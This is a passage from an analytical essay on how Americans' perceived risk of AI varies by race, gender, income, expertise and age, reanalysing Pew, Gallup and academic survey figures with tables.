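| | Negative | Positive | Equally both | Not sure | Negative, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 15% | 30% | 12% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 18% | 29% | 18% | 43% |
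| Black | 35% | 15% | 32% | 18% | 43% |
| Asian | 24% | 30% | 38% | 8% | 26% |

The last column leaves out people who weren't sure. Among white adults, 43 + 15 + 30 = 88% gave an opinion, and 43 out of 88 is 49%. The same steps give 36 out of 83 for Hispanic adults, 35 out of 82 for Black adults and 24 out of 92 for Asian adults.

Leaving out unsure people shrinks the gap between white and Black adults from 8 points to 6. The 6-point gap has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, based on the margins Gottfried and colleagues give for each group, so it is only just statistically significant. Unsure Black adults may have leaned towards worry, but more than three-quarters of them would have had to expect harm for Black adults to match white adults.

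The gaps are less certain when the question is about people's own lives. A third of white adults expected AI to affect them negatively, compared with 26% of Black and Hispanic adults and 20% of Asian adults. But 27% of Black adults weren't sure, and among people with an opinion, the figures are 41% for white adults, 36% for Black adults and 35% for Hispanic adults. Those gaps are about as large as their margins of error. There is no sign that white adults are less pessimistic than Black and Hispanic adults, and they may be slightly more so.

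Black and white adults were equally likely (15%) to expect AI to have a positive effect on society, but half of Black adults chose "equally both" or "not sure", compared with 42% of white adults.

Asian adults stood out far more than white adults did, as the only group in which more people expected to gain personally from AI (41%) than to lose (20%). Even so, about six in ten or more Asian, white and Hispanic adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, as did more than half of Black adults.

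Pew interviewed people only in English and Spanish, so its results for Asian adults cover only English speakers. Asian immigrants who speak little English may hold different views. Asian adults still differed from other groups after Pew accounted for gender, age, income and education. Pew doesn't report the same check for the smaller gap between white and Black adults.

Asian optimism about AI is similar to the earlier finding that Taiwanese-American men rated the risks of technological hazards as low as white men did. But white Americans are the least optimistic group about AI.

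### Trust in AI among non-white Americans

Pew asked about the overall effect of AI, while *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) measured trust. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers surveyed about 12,900 Americans on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like..." and then rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that AI will produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe and secure to use. Each participant's trust score combined the three ratings.

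Non-white participants, and Black participants in particular, had higher trust scores than white participants. Among people of the same gender and age who were equally familiar with AI tools, non-white participants scored 0.13 points higher on the five-point scale. Women and nonbinary people scored 0.22 points lower than men. Both differences are small, but the racial one surprised the researchers, who noted that earlier work had found no significant effect of race on attitudes to AI.

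The score measures trust in AI systems, not in the companies that build them. Only the third statement concerns safety, and the paper reports the combined score, so non-white participants might have scored higher because they thought AI was more accurate or more useful, without thinking it was safer.

The sample seems unlikely to be nationally representative, although the researchers describe it that way. About two-thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. People aged 65 and over made up less than 3% of a typical month's sample, compared with a quarter of Pew's respondents. Black Americans who sign up for paid online studies may also be unusually comfortable with technology.

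All three statements were favourable to AI, so people who tend to agree with any survey statement would appear trusting. If that tendency were more common among non-white participants, it could produce a gap of 0.13 points without any difference in trust. Pew avoided this problem by offering a range of outcomes from very positive to very negative, and it found no difference in optimism between Black and white adults. The tendency to agree may therefore explain the gap, though the two surveys also differed in their dates, samples and questions.

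### Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people

Oliver Haimson, who studies technology and marginalised groups at the University of Michigan, told The Advocate that his team had been studying how transgender people understood augmented reality. Participants kept bringing up doubts about AI without being asked. The team then surveyed different groups to compare their attitudes to AI.

*Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (Haimson, 2025) describes a survey of 742 people that combined a nationally representative sample with extra transgender, nonbinary, disabled and racial minority participants. The questions covered how favourably participants saw AI, whether they planned to use it, and whether they thought it would improve their lives or jobs. A low score could therefore mean that someone finds AI useless rather than dangerous.

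Thumbwind's *AI Attitudes Study Shows Stark Divide Among Marginalized Groups* (2025) gives some of the study's average scores on a seven-point scale, where higher scores mean more positive attitudes.

| Group | Average attitude to AI |
|---|---|
| Men | 5.32 |
| Women | 4.96 |
| Transgender people | 4.12 |
| Nonbinary people | 3.84 |

The gap between men and nonbinary people was about four times as large as the gap between men and women. Disabled people were also significantly more negative about AI than non-disabled people, especially if they were neurodivergent or had a mental health condition.

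The university announced these results under the headline *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025), which overstates them. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4, women leaned positive, transgender people were close to neutral, and only nonbinary people averaged below the midpoint, by a small margin.

Black participants were more positive about AI than white participants. Haimson's team had predicted the opposite, because researchers have documented many cases of racial bias in AI.

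Haimson suggests that transgender and disabled people are wary of AI because it often harms them. Facial recognition systems misclassify transgender and nonbinary people, and software that sorts everyone into fixed categories works badly for people who don't fit them. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Facial recognition has also led police to arrest innocent Black people, yet Black participants in the same study were more positive about AI than average. Either these harms don't affect attitudes much, or something else outweighs them for Black Americans.

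Age and politics could account for part of the difference. Transgender and nonbinary Americans are younger and further left than the average American, and in Pew's survey younger people and Democrats were more likely to expect AI to harm society. Thumbwind reports that the differences in the Michigan study remained significant after the researchers adjusted for income, education and exposure to technology, a list that doesn't include age or politics.

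*I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a later study of chatbot use for health and relationship advice, found a similar pattern. A third of transgender respondents felt positive about chatbots, compared with 72.5% of other LGBTQ+ respondents and 83.3% of everyone else. These groups were probably tiny; for instance, the study's percentages for transgender respondents are what 7 and 13 people out of 21 would produce. Most people in every group also used a chatbot at least daily, while only about a quarter of American adults do.

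Some participants in that study objected to AI on ethical or social grounds. One transgender woman had never used a chatbot and expected to feel very negative about doing so. The researchers thought better design or stronger safeguards probably wouldn't change the minds of people like her. If so, low scores in these surveys may partly reflect a moral objection to AI, which someone could hold without thinking AI puts them in danger.

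### Why aren't Black Americans more worried?

Haimson thinks the positive views among Black participants may reflect "a pragmatic or hopeful openness" to technology. That mostly restates the result, and several more specific explanations are possible.

Black Americans might expect greater benefits from AI. This would explain the results of the Michigan study, whose questions were largely about benefits, but not Pew's, because Black and white adults in that survey were equally likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on society. Expected benefits better explain the views of Asian Americans, since 60% of Asian American workers use chatbots in their jobs, compared with 36% or 37% of workers in the other groups.

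Black and white Americans don't differ much in their experience with AI either. In Pew's survey, 49% of Black adults and 46% of white adults used chatbots, and 44% and 41% had heard a lot about them. Among Asian adults, 70% used chatbots and 47% used them daily, which might have made them more relaxed about AI. But Pew didn't control for chatbot use, and people who are optimistic about AI are probably more likely to start using chatbots.

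There are larger differences in what Black and white Americans use chatbots for.

| Use chatbots to get | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or advice | 7% | 13% | 15% | 17% |
| News | 10% | 17% | 18% | 29% |
| Diet and fitness information | 16% | 25% | 21% | 31% |
| Medical advice | 18% | 23% | 21% | 39% |

People who find it helpful to confide in a chatbot may be less inclined to see AI as a threat. But Black adults were only 8 percentage points more likely than white adults to use chatbots for emotional support. Even if none of those extra users expected AI to harm society, the difference in use would explain only 3 or 4 points of the original 8-point gap, and its true contribution is surely smaller.

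Age makes the result more puzzling. Black and Hispanic Americans are younger on average than white Americans, and younger people are more pessimistic about AI, so we would expect them to be more negative about it. We would expect the same based on party affiliation, because most Black Americans are Democrats.

Religion might matter, since Black Americans are more religious than white Americans on average and may be less inclined to think that a machine will decide humanity's future, but none of these surveys tested that idea. Cheng and colleagues found that non-white participants were more likely to compare AI to a god or a genie, while white participants more often compared it to a search engine. People who compared AI to a god trusted it slightly more, by 0.16 points. However, only 141 participants made that comparison, so even if all of them had been non-white, this would have raised the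 average trust score of non-white participants by less than 0.01 points. Comparing AI to a god also isn't a good measure of religious belief, and some participants meant the comparison as a warning.

Confidence in using AI might also explain differences in perceived risk, because people tend to be less afraid of things they feel they control. Pew asked chatbot users how confident they were, but its chapter on race covers only use, awareness and opinions. Black and white adults have similar levels of use and awareness, so there is little reason to expect a big difference in their confidence.

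None of these explanations accounts for the gap between Black and white Americans, but that gap is only about 6 points and barely statistically significant, so it may not need much explaining. More importantly, the large racial difference in the older surveys, where non-white people rated almost every hazard as riskier, does not appear for AI.

### Facial recognition, policing and hiring

A general question about AI probably makes people think of chatbots. In Pew's survey, about three in ten Americans named a chatbot when asked what kind of AI first came to mind, while hardly anyone would have been thinking of software that police or employers might use on them. Unlike a chatbot, which people choose to open, such software is used on people without their choosing it, as when a camera scans their face.

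*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Beets and colleagues in which Black respondents tended to be more concerned than white respondents that AI would increase discrimination based on health risks. Something similar has already happened. Brookings describes health care algorithms that estimated how ill patients were from past spending on their hospital care. The algorithms underestimated how ill Black patients were and denied them access to care they needed.

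Pew Research Center's *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police* reports an older survey in which roughly half of Black respondents were sure that officers would use facial recognition to watch Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods more often than others. Only around one in five thought facial recognition would make policing fairer. These figures show a level of suspicion that the general question about AI doesn't capture, though they don't show how Black and white Americans differ.

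The results on hiring are more mixed. Most Black adults in Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) considered racial bias in hiring a major problem. Capital B reports that, among people who saw such bias as a problem, 47% of Black adults, 54% of white and Hispanic adults, and 64% of Asian adults said AI would make it better. Black adults in this group were the most likely to say AI would make it worse, at 20%, compared with 13% of all adults who answered.

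Black adults were the most sceptical group, but they were still more than twice as likely to expect things to get better as to get worse. They may have been comparing AI with human recruiters, whom many of them consider biased. The racial comparison is also a little unfair, because it leaves out everyone who doesn't think hiring is biased. White people who think hiring is biased may differ from other white people in ways that affect their opinion of AI.

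Two small studies suggest that Black Americans' doubts are often about the people who use AI. Brookings published a survey of 58 Black women, recruited through community and personal networks. In it, 81% saw many beneficial applications for AI and 53% felt anxious about its future uses, so at least a third felt both ways. Much of their distrust was of the institutions using AI. Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington, in *Promise or Peril?*, held workshops on AI in health care with 18 Black adults, who were cautiously optimistic about the technology but doubted the people who would use it. All three researchers work for Google, which may have an interest in the finding of optimism. Neither study included white participants, so neither can show a racial difference.

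The power explanation, which predicts the widest gaps for hazards that some people impose on others, fits this evidence better than it fits the general polls. White Americans may see less risk than Black Americans in police use of facial recognition, even though they are at least as pessimistic about AI overall. But these surveys asked different people different questions, several years apart. To test this, researchers would need to ask the same people how dangerous they consider chatbots, facial recognition and automated hiring, and compare the racial gaps.

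### Has anyone tested for a white male effect?

No study seems to have reported perceived AI risk separately for white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women, so the white male effect remains untested for AI.

Pew's published figures limit what such a test could find. Among people with an opinion, about 41% of men and 51% of women expected AI to have a negative effect on society. The table shows two ways of combining that gap with the racial results, assuming that white people make up 60% of adults and each group has as many men as women.

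| Estimated share expecting a negative effect | If the gender gap is the same in every group | If only white people have a gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 44% | 41% |
| White women | 54% | 57% |
| Black men | 38% | 43% |
| Black women | 48% | 43% |
| Asian men | 21% | 26% |
| Asian women | 31% | 26% |

The right-hand column most closely matches what Flynn and colleagues thought they had found in 1994. Even in that column, white men would be about as pessimistic as Black adults and much more pessimistic than Asian adults. White men could be much less pessimistic than Black adults only if men in other racial groups were more pessimistic than women. Race and gender may still interact, but white men are very unlikely to be the least worried group on this question. A question about danger alone could produce a different result.

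Cheng and colleagues came closer to testing whether the gender gap differs by race. Their survey included about 4,400 non-white participants, enough to detect a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation between the white and non-white gender gaps. But their model of trust included race and gender only as separate traits, so it couldn't show whether the gap varied by race. They did compare white men, Black women and other combined groups, but only on the metaphors participants chose for AI. They have released their dataset, so someone else may be able to run the test for trust in AI, though not for perceived risk.

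Pew's survey is too small to compare the gender gap among Black adults with the gap among white adults. It included 505 Black adults, or about 250 of each gender, so the difference between the two gaps would have a margin of error of about 10 points, larger than the national gender gap of 7 points.

If the true gender gap were 7 points among white adults and zero among Black adults, researchers would need about 1,500 each of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, or 6,000 people in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 3,000 Black respondents would be about six times as many as Pew had. If the sample needed as much weighting as Pew's, the total would rise by roughly a quarter. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people.

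Researchers would need samples of a similar size for Hispanic Americans and for Asian Americans, with interviews in several Asian languages. Pooling everyone into one non-white group would be cheaper, but it would average together the answers of Black and Asian adults, which differed by 17 points in Pew's survey. Researchers could save more by asking for several ratings of how dangerous AI is and averaging them, as the 1994 survey did with its 25 hazards. Adding a few of those older hazards would also show whether white men still rate them as less risky than other people do.

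## Do richer, better educated and more expert people see less risk in AI?

Income, education and expertise are also forms of social advantage, and they follow the older pattern more closely than race does. Rich Americans are less pessimistic about AI than poor ones, and AI experts are far less pessimistic than the public. But much of the difference is in how much good these groups expect from AI. When asked only about dangers in one American survey, better educated people were about as worried as everyone else, and richer people were slightly more worried.

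### Pew's results by income

Gottfried and colleagues sorted respondents to Pew's February 2026 survey into three tiers by family income. The table shows how each tier expected AI to affect society over the next 20 years.

| | Negative | Positive | Equally both | Not sure | Negative, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 40% | 14% | 27% | 19% | 49% |
| Middle income | 42% | 16% | 31% | 11% | 47% |
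| Upper income | 33% | 23% | 36% | 8% | 36% |

In the first column, upper-income adults were only 7 points less likely than lower-income adults to expect harm, but lower-income adults were more than twice as likely to be unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting harm was 49% in the lower tier (40 out of 40 + 14 + 27 = 81), 47% in the middle tier (42 out of 89) and 36% in the upper tier (33 out of 92). Leaving out unsure adults therefore roughly doubles the gap between the lower and upper tiers, to between 13 and 14 points.

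The true gap could be smaller if unsure people leaned differently from the rest of their income tier, but it probably wouldn't disappear. Even if none of the unsure lower-income adults leaned towards expecting harm, 40% of that tier would still expect it, compared with about 36% of the upper tier.

Pessimism doesn't fall steadily as income rises, because the lower and middle tiers gave similar answers. Only the upper tier stands apart.

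Income made more difference when Pew asked about people's own lives.

| | Negative | Positive | Not sure | Negative, among people with an opinion | Positive, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 32% | 17% | 27% | 44% | 24% |
| Middle income | 32% | 22% | 16% | 39% | 27% |
| Upper income | 24% | 34% | 11% | 27% | 38% |

Upper-income adults were twice as likely as lower-income adults to expect AI to be good for them, and theirs was the only income tier in which more people expected to gain than to lose. They were both more hopeful and less fearful than lower-income adults. Excluding people who were unsure, the gaps were about 15 points in positive expectations and 17 points in negative ones. With unsure people included, the gaps were 17 and 8 points, which makes the two groups appear to disagree mostly about benefits.

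Upper-income adults have also heard more about AI. In the upper tier, 60% had heard a lot about it, compared with 44% in the lower tier. But this explains very little of the gap. Among people with an opinion, those who had heard a lot were about 5 points less likely to expect harm to society than those who had heard a little, so a 16-point difference in awareness would account for less than 1 point. Chatbot use differs more, at 66% of the upper tier and 41% of the lower tier, and could explain more of the gap, though here too the causation could run either way.

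Some of the income gap may also reflect race, since Asian Americans have high average incomes and are unusually optimistic about AI. If Asian adults made up 12% of the upper income tier and 4% of the lower tier, their answers would explain less than 2 points of the gap in negative expectations for society.

### Why income can point in opposite directions

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* reports a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults that found a different result on income. The researchers drew respondents from a commercial panel and matched them to the census by age, gender, education, region and race. The sample therefore resembles the country on those traits, but it isn't random like Pew's.

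The survey measured four attitudes on seven-point scales. The first, concern, averaged people's worry about eight possible outcomes, including fake photos and audio in an election, losing a satisfying job to AI, over-policing of certain communities through facial recognition, and robots caring for the elderly. The other three were support for developing AI further, views on whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and views on whether it would be good or bad for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life.

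The table shows how much each trait raised or lowered these scores, with the other traits held constant. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Concern | Support for development | Benefits outweigh risks | Positive effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education, per step | −0.03 | **0.08** | **0.11** | **0.05** |
| Income, per step | **0.04** | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Being white | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
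| Being a woman | **0.27** | **−0.36** | **−0.28** | **−0.27** |
| Having used an AI tool | **−0.26** | **0.86** | **0.65** | **0.53** |

Better educated people were no less concerned about the eight outcomes, but they supported AI more and viewed its benefits more favorably. By contrast, people with more education saw less risk from the older hazards in the survey that Satterfield and colleagues used. Being white predicted none of the four attitudes, although the comparison group pooled all non-white respondents.

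Higher income went with slightly *more* concern. The effect is tiny, since a difference of about seven steps on the income scale matches the difference between men and women. It could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested seven demographic traits against four attitudes. With 28 tests, one or two would look significant at the 5% level even if none of the traits mattered.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't contradict Pew. The 2024 model compares rich and poor people with the same education and experience of AI, but rich people tend to have more of both. To see how much this matters, we can compare a poorer group with a hypothetical richer one that is six steps higher on the income scale, two steps higher in education and 25 percentage points more likely to have used an AI tool. The 25 points match the gap in chatbot use between Pew's upper and lower tiers.

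| Effect of being in the richer group | Concern | Benefits outweigh risks |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps of income | +0.24 | −0.12 |
| Two steps of education | −0.06 | +0.22 |
| More use of AI | −0.07 | +0.16 |
| **Total** | **about +0.1** | **about +0.3** |

In this calculation, the richer group is both more worried about the dangers of AI and more convinced that AI is worth having. A pollster who asked about the dangers would report that rich people fear AI more, while one who asked whether AI is worth having would report that they fear it less. The number of steps is a guess and several of these coefficients could be zero, so the totals only illustrate how the two questions could give opposite results.

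The 2024 survey may also have included few people as well off as Pew's upper tier, where nearly all of Pew's income gap appears, because its median income fell in the $40,000 to $49,000 category. The researchers set out to examine age, but their table of results has no coefficient for it. Older workers tend to earn more than younger ones, so some of the apparent effect of income could be an effect of age.

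### AI experts and the public

AI experts earn their living from the technology, have some say in what gets built, and can probably find other work if a product fails. If these advantages make people feel safer, experts should see less risk than the public does.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Misalignments in AI Perception*. They asked 119 academic AI experts to rate the same 71 statements about the next ten years that 1,100 members of the German public had rated. The scores again run from −100 to +100. The journal *AI & Society* published a later version as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

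| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25 | +13 |
| Risk to oneself | +19 | +35 |
| Benefit | +15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

All four differences are statistically significant. Going by the reported test statistics, the two groups differed by about 0.5 standard deviations on risk and 0.6 on benefit. The experts still leaned towards calling these developments risky, and their average overall rating was close to neutral.

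Experts also gave risk less weight in their overall judgements. Risk counted about a third as much as benefit for experts, and about half as much for the public. By these estimates, a development that seemed 30 points riskier would lose about 11 points of overall value for a member of the public and about 6 for an expert. People who saw high risk tended to see little benefit, but this link was much weaker among experts (a correlation of −0.30, against −0.64 for the public), so an expert was more likely to consider AI both dangerous and useful.

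The comparison covers only risk to the respondent personally. The researchers also asked about risk to society, but they dropped those answers because they correlated very strongly with the personal ones. A strong correlation doesn't show that the gap between experts and the public would be the same on both questions. If every expert rated the risk to society 15 points above the risk to themselves, and members of the public rated the two equally, the two ratings could correlate perfectly within each group while the gap between the groups disappeared on the question about society. The researchers have released the data, so someone could check this.

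*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, which Pew carried out in 2024 with 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts. Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a positive effect on the United States | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
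| Expect AI to harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Very worried about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Very worried about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Very worried about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Very worried about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |

A third of the public didn't know whether AI would help or harm them. Among people who took a side, 64% of the public and 16% of the experts expected harm, a gap of 48 points, compared with 28 points when undecided people are included.

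The questions in the bottom half of the table are about particular dangers. Experts were much less worried than the public about jobs and human connection, but just as worried about bias and inaccurate information. Both groups were more afraid that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

### Do experts know better, or are they better off?

Knowledge of AI seems to change which dangers people take seriously, without making them less worried about everything. Experts' greater calm about AI doesn't extend to bias and inaccuracy, even though these are technical problems they study. Experts were also much more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs (62%, compared with 33% of the public), perhaps because they knew more about driverless vehicles.

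Studies of the general public also conflict. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* cites German research by Said and colleagues, who found that people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and greater benefits. But Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw greater risks.

The answers better fit the idea that experts see less risk because AI is good for them. Experts differed most from the public on whether AI would benefit them personally, and they also differed widely on job losses, which their own position protects them from. They didn't differ on bias or inaccuracy, which their position does little to prevent. This isn't conclusive, since experts might also expect fewer job losses because they know how often AI fails at real work.

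Experts at universities and companies may know similar amounts about AI but have different stakes in it. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts who worked for companies, so knowing a lot about AI clearly doesn't guarantee trust in the companies that sell it. This difference in trust may not extend to perceived risk, and experts who already trusted companies may have been more likely to work for them.

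Some of the gap also comes from who becomes an expert. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. For the overall figure to be 56%, about three-quarters of the experts who answered must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, so the shortage of women explains 6 or 7 points of the 39-point gap with the public.

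Age may also explain part of the gap between experts and the public in the German comparison. The experts had a median age of 36.5 and the public a median age of 51, and *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, which analysed the same public sample, found that older people saw more risk.

Opinions about AI presumably also affect who joins the field. People who think AI is doing great harm are less likely to do a doctorate in it, though some join because they want to make it safer. The way Brauner and colleagues recruited experts adds to the problem. They contacted about 450 researchers, starting with their own academic networks, and encouraged them to forward the invitation. Of the 119 respondents they kept, 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities, 51 said they were well informed and 11 claimed only basic knowledge.

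Researchers could separate these explanations by following a group of students from before their first AI course until several years into their careers. If those who later became experts were less worried from the start, selection would explain the gap. If they became less worried as they learned, knowledge would be a better explanation. If their views changed only when they started earning money from AI, the benefit explanation would look strong.

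### Are educated workers becoming more worried?

Well-educated people were mostly safe from older industrial hazards, since few of them lived near a refinery or worked in one. But AI is good at office work, which many of them do. If advantaged people feel safe because they are less exposed to harm, educated workers should feel less safe as AI improves.

There is some evidence that college-educated workers have become almost as worried as other workers about losing their jobs to technology. Gallup, an American polling company, asks workers whether they worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete. Between 2021 and 2023, the share who said they did rose from 8% to 20% among college-educated workers and stayed at about 24% among others. The gap shrank from 16 points to 4, which is small enough to be sampling error. HR Dive puts the 2023 sample at just over 1,000 workers, and if half of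 them had degrees, the margin of error on the gap would be about 5 points.

A large salary still made workers feel safer in 2023, although a degree no longer made much difference. That year, 17% of workers earning at least $100,000 were worried, compared with 27% of those earning less, and worry had risen more among the lower earners. This matches Pew's 2026 results, where only the upper income tier differed from the others.

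Worry has grown since then. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of all workers feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years, compared with 73% in 2025. Neither overall figure shows whether graduates became more worried than other people.

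Fewer workers expect to lose their jobs than worry about it. According to LatestLY (2026), a Gallup survey in February found that about 18% thought technology was likely to eliminate their role within five years, up from 15% the year before. People can worry about something they consider unlikely, so asking about worry makes the threat look larger than asking about likelihood.

College-educated people have also become gloomy about finding work. Axios' *College-educated workers think the job market is as bad as it was* (2026) reports that only 19% of employees with a degree thought it was a good time to look for a decent job, compared with 35% of those without one. Until 2024, people with more advanced degrees were more optimistic. AI may have contributed to the change, but these answers don't measure perceived AI risk. Hiring was weak across the economy and weaker still in white-collar industries,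 which would make graduates pessimistic whatever they thought about AI.

The damage that graduates fear had not clearly appeared in unemployment figures by summer 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used official American survey data from June, July and August, when new graduates look for their first jobs. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with previous summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job added nearly 2 percentage points to the graduates' rate, but this broader measure showed no significant increase either.

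The worried workers may still be right. Recent graduates are only a small part of the educated workforce, and a 45-year-old accountant may be thinking about the next ten years rather than last summer's job market. Unemployment figures also miss graduates who settle for a worse job than they expected.

Upper-income Americans could be relaxed about AI because they are protected from it, or because it hasn't hurt them yet. The *PNAS Nexus* study treated people without a university education as the most exposed to AI, and if that is right, a degree should continue to protect people. If AI instead starts to eliminate many well-paid office jobs, the power explanation predicts that the income gap in Pew's survey will shrink and perhaps reverse. Identity protection could also predict this change, since people whose status depends on their profession would then have a motive to see AI as dangerous.

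## Do age, politics and country follow the pattern?

Young Americans now expect more harm from AI than older Americans do, as research on earlier hazards might lead us to predict, since they have less money and power. But five years ago they were the least worried age group. Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats and now tend to be less worried. Between countries, the pattern roughly reverses, with people in rich countries often more pessimistic about AI than people in poorer ones.

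### Young adults use AI most and expect the most harm

*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of Americans under 30 used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. Under-30s were also the age group most likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society and on themselves. The table gives both results with and without respondents who weren't sure.

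| Age | Negative for society | Among people with an opinion | Negative for themselves | Among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48% | 52% | 37% | 43% |
| 30–49 | 39% | 44% | 30% | 37% |
| 50–64 | 38% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 65 and over | 35% | 44% | 28% | 41% |

Pessimism seems to fall steadily with age in the first column, mostly because 21% of the oldest group weren't sure, compared with 8% of the youngest. Among people with an opinion, the three older groups were equally pessimistic about society, and under-30s differed from them by 8 points. The youngest and oldest groups were similarly pessimistic about their own lives. In each age group, between 61% and 65% said AI was advancing too quickly.

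Another survey found a wider age gap than Pew's. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two polls of about 1,300 American adults each, most of whom took part in both. In the poll conducted in June and July, 47% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. The gap is still 17 points when people who were unsure are left out. However, the poll included only 213 people under 30, so the margin of error on the gap is about 11 points, and the true figure could be close to Pew's.

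Young people's greater use of AI doesn't explain their pessimism. In the Annenberg poll, 29% of heavy users expected a negative effect, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Going by that difference, under-30s should have been more optimistic than older adults.

### How young adults caught up

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Park reports the results up to June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

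| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

For the first time, a majority of under-30s said they were more concerned than excited. Among people over 30, most of the increase in concern came between 2021 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared, but among under-30s concern has kept rising. The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11% over the five years.

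On this question, though, the oldest group was at least as worried as the youngest. One reason may be that the question measures worry relative to enthusiasm, which is rare among older people (only 4% were more excited than concerned). The February question also let people say they weren't sure, and a fifth of the oldest group did. In June, 98% of respondents chose one of Pew's three main answers, so most people who were unsure must have done so too.

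Adults under 30 have become more likely than adults overall to say that AI does more harm than good. In 2023, 30% of them told Gallup this, compared with 40% of all adults. By 2026, the figures were 47% and 39%, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

### Is youth a disadvantage?

Young adults earn less than middle-aged ones, own less and hold fewer positions of power, so their pessimism fits the power explanation. However, they were just as disadvantaged in 2021, when they worried least. Something else must have changed, either in AI or in what young people believe about it.

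Work is the obvious possible explanation, but the polling evidence for it is mixed. AI now does many of the tasks that companies used to give to junior staff, and The Washington Times (2026) reports an Axios-Harris poll in which 42% of Generation Z expected AI to harm their job opportunities. But in the Annenberg poll from February and March, among people who were working, 33% of under-30s worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 48% of people aged 30 to 49 and 40% of those aged 50 to 64. Young people may be more afraid of never getting the job they trained for than of losing the one they have, and a question about current jobs wouldn't measure that fear.

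Polls disagree about whether young people are more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on the number of jobs in the country. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described Generation Z as the most pessimistic generation. In May, CBS News (2026) found that under-30s were the least likely age group to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (57%, compared with 70% of people aged 45 to 64). In Pew's June survey, 73% of under-30s expected fewer jobs, up 12 points in two years and level with everyone else below retirement age.

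The Annenberg polls also included questions about the effect AI would have on particular areas of life, and young and old people often differed more on these than on jobs. The percentages below exclude people who weren't sure.

| Expect AI to have a negative effect on | 18–29 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Household utility costs | 70% | 38% |
| The environment | 71% | 45% |
| The creative arts | 62% | 38% |
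| Education and skills | 54% | 33% |
| Jobs | 73% | 56% |
| The accuracy of online news | 66% | 50% |
| Privacy and data security | 76% | 71% |

The first two rows concern AI data centres, which use a lot of electricity. A higher electricity bill hurts people with low incomes most, and young people will live longest with any damage to the climate. Both results therefore fit the idea that people see more risk when they are more exposed to it. But young people worry more about the environment in general, so part of the gap may have little to do with AI.

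Politics can't explain much of the age gap. Young Americans lean towards the Democrats, who are more pessimistic about AI, but the parties differed by only 6 points on AI's effect on society in Pew's February survey. Even if under-30s were 20 points more Democratic than the oldest group, that would account for about 1 point of the 13-point gap between them.

Youth is also temporary, unlike race or gender. A 22-year-old with a low salary may expect to be comfortable at 45, while someone who loses a job at 58 has less time to recover. So it's hard to say which age group is more vulnerable to AI, and surveys that report age and income separately don't help. If disadvantage explains worry about AI, poor young people should be more worried than rich young people, and the gap between young and old should shrink among people with similar incomes.

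### When conservatives were more worried

The first evidence suggested that conservatives see more danger in AI than other people do. If AI were like the hazards in the 1994 study, we would expect them to see less, because the white men with very low risk scores in that study were more conservative than other people.

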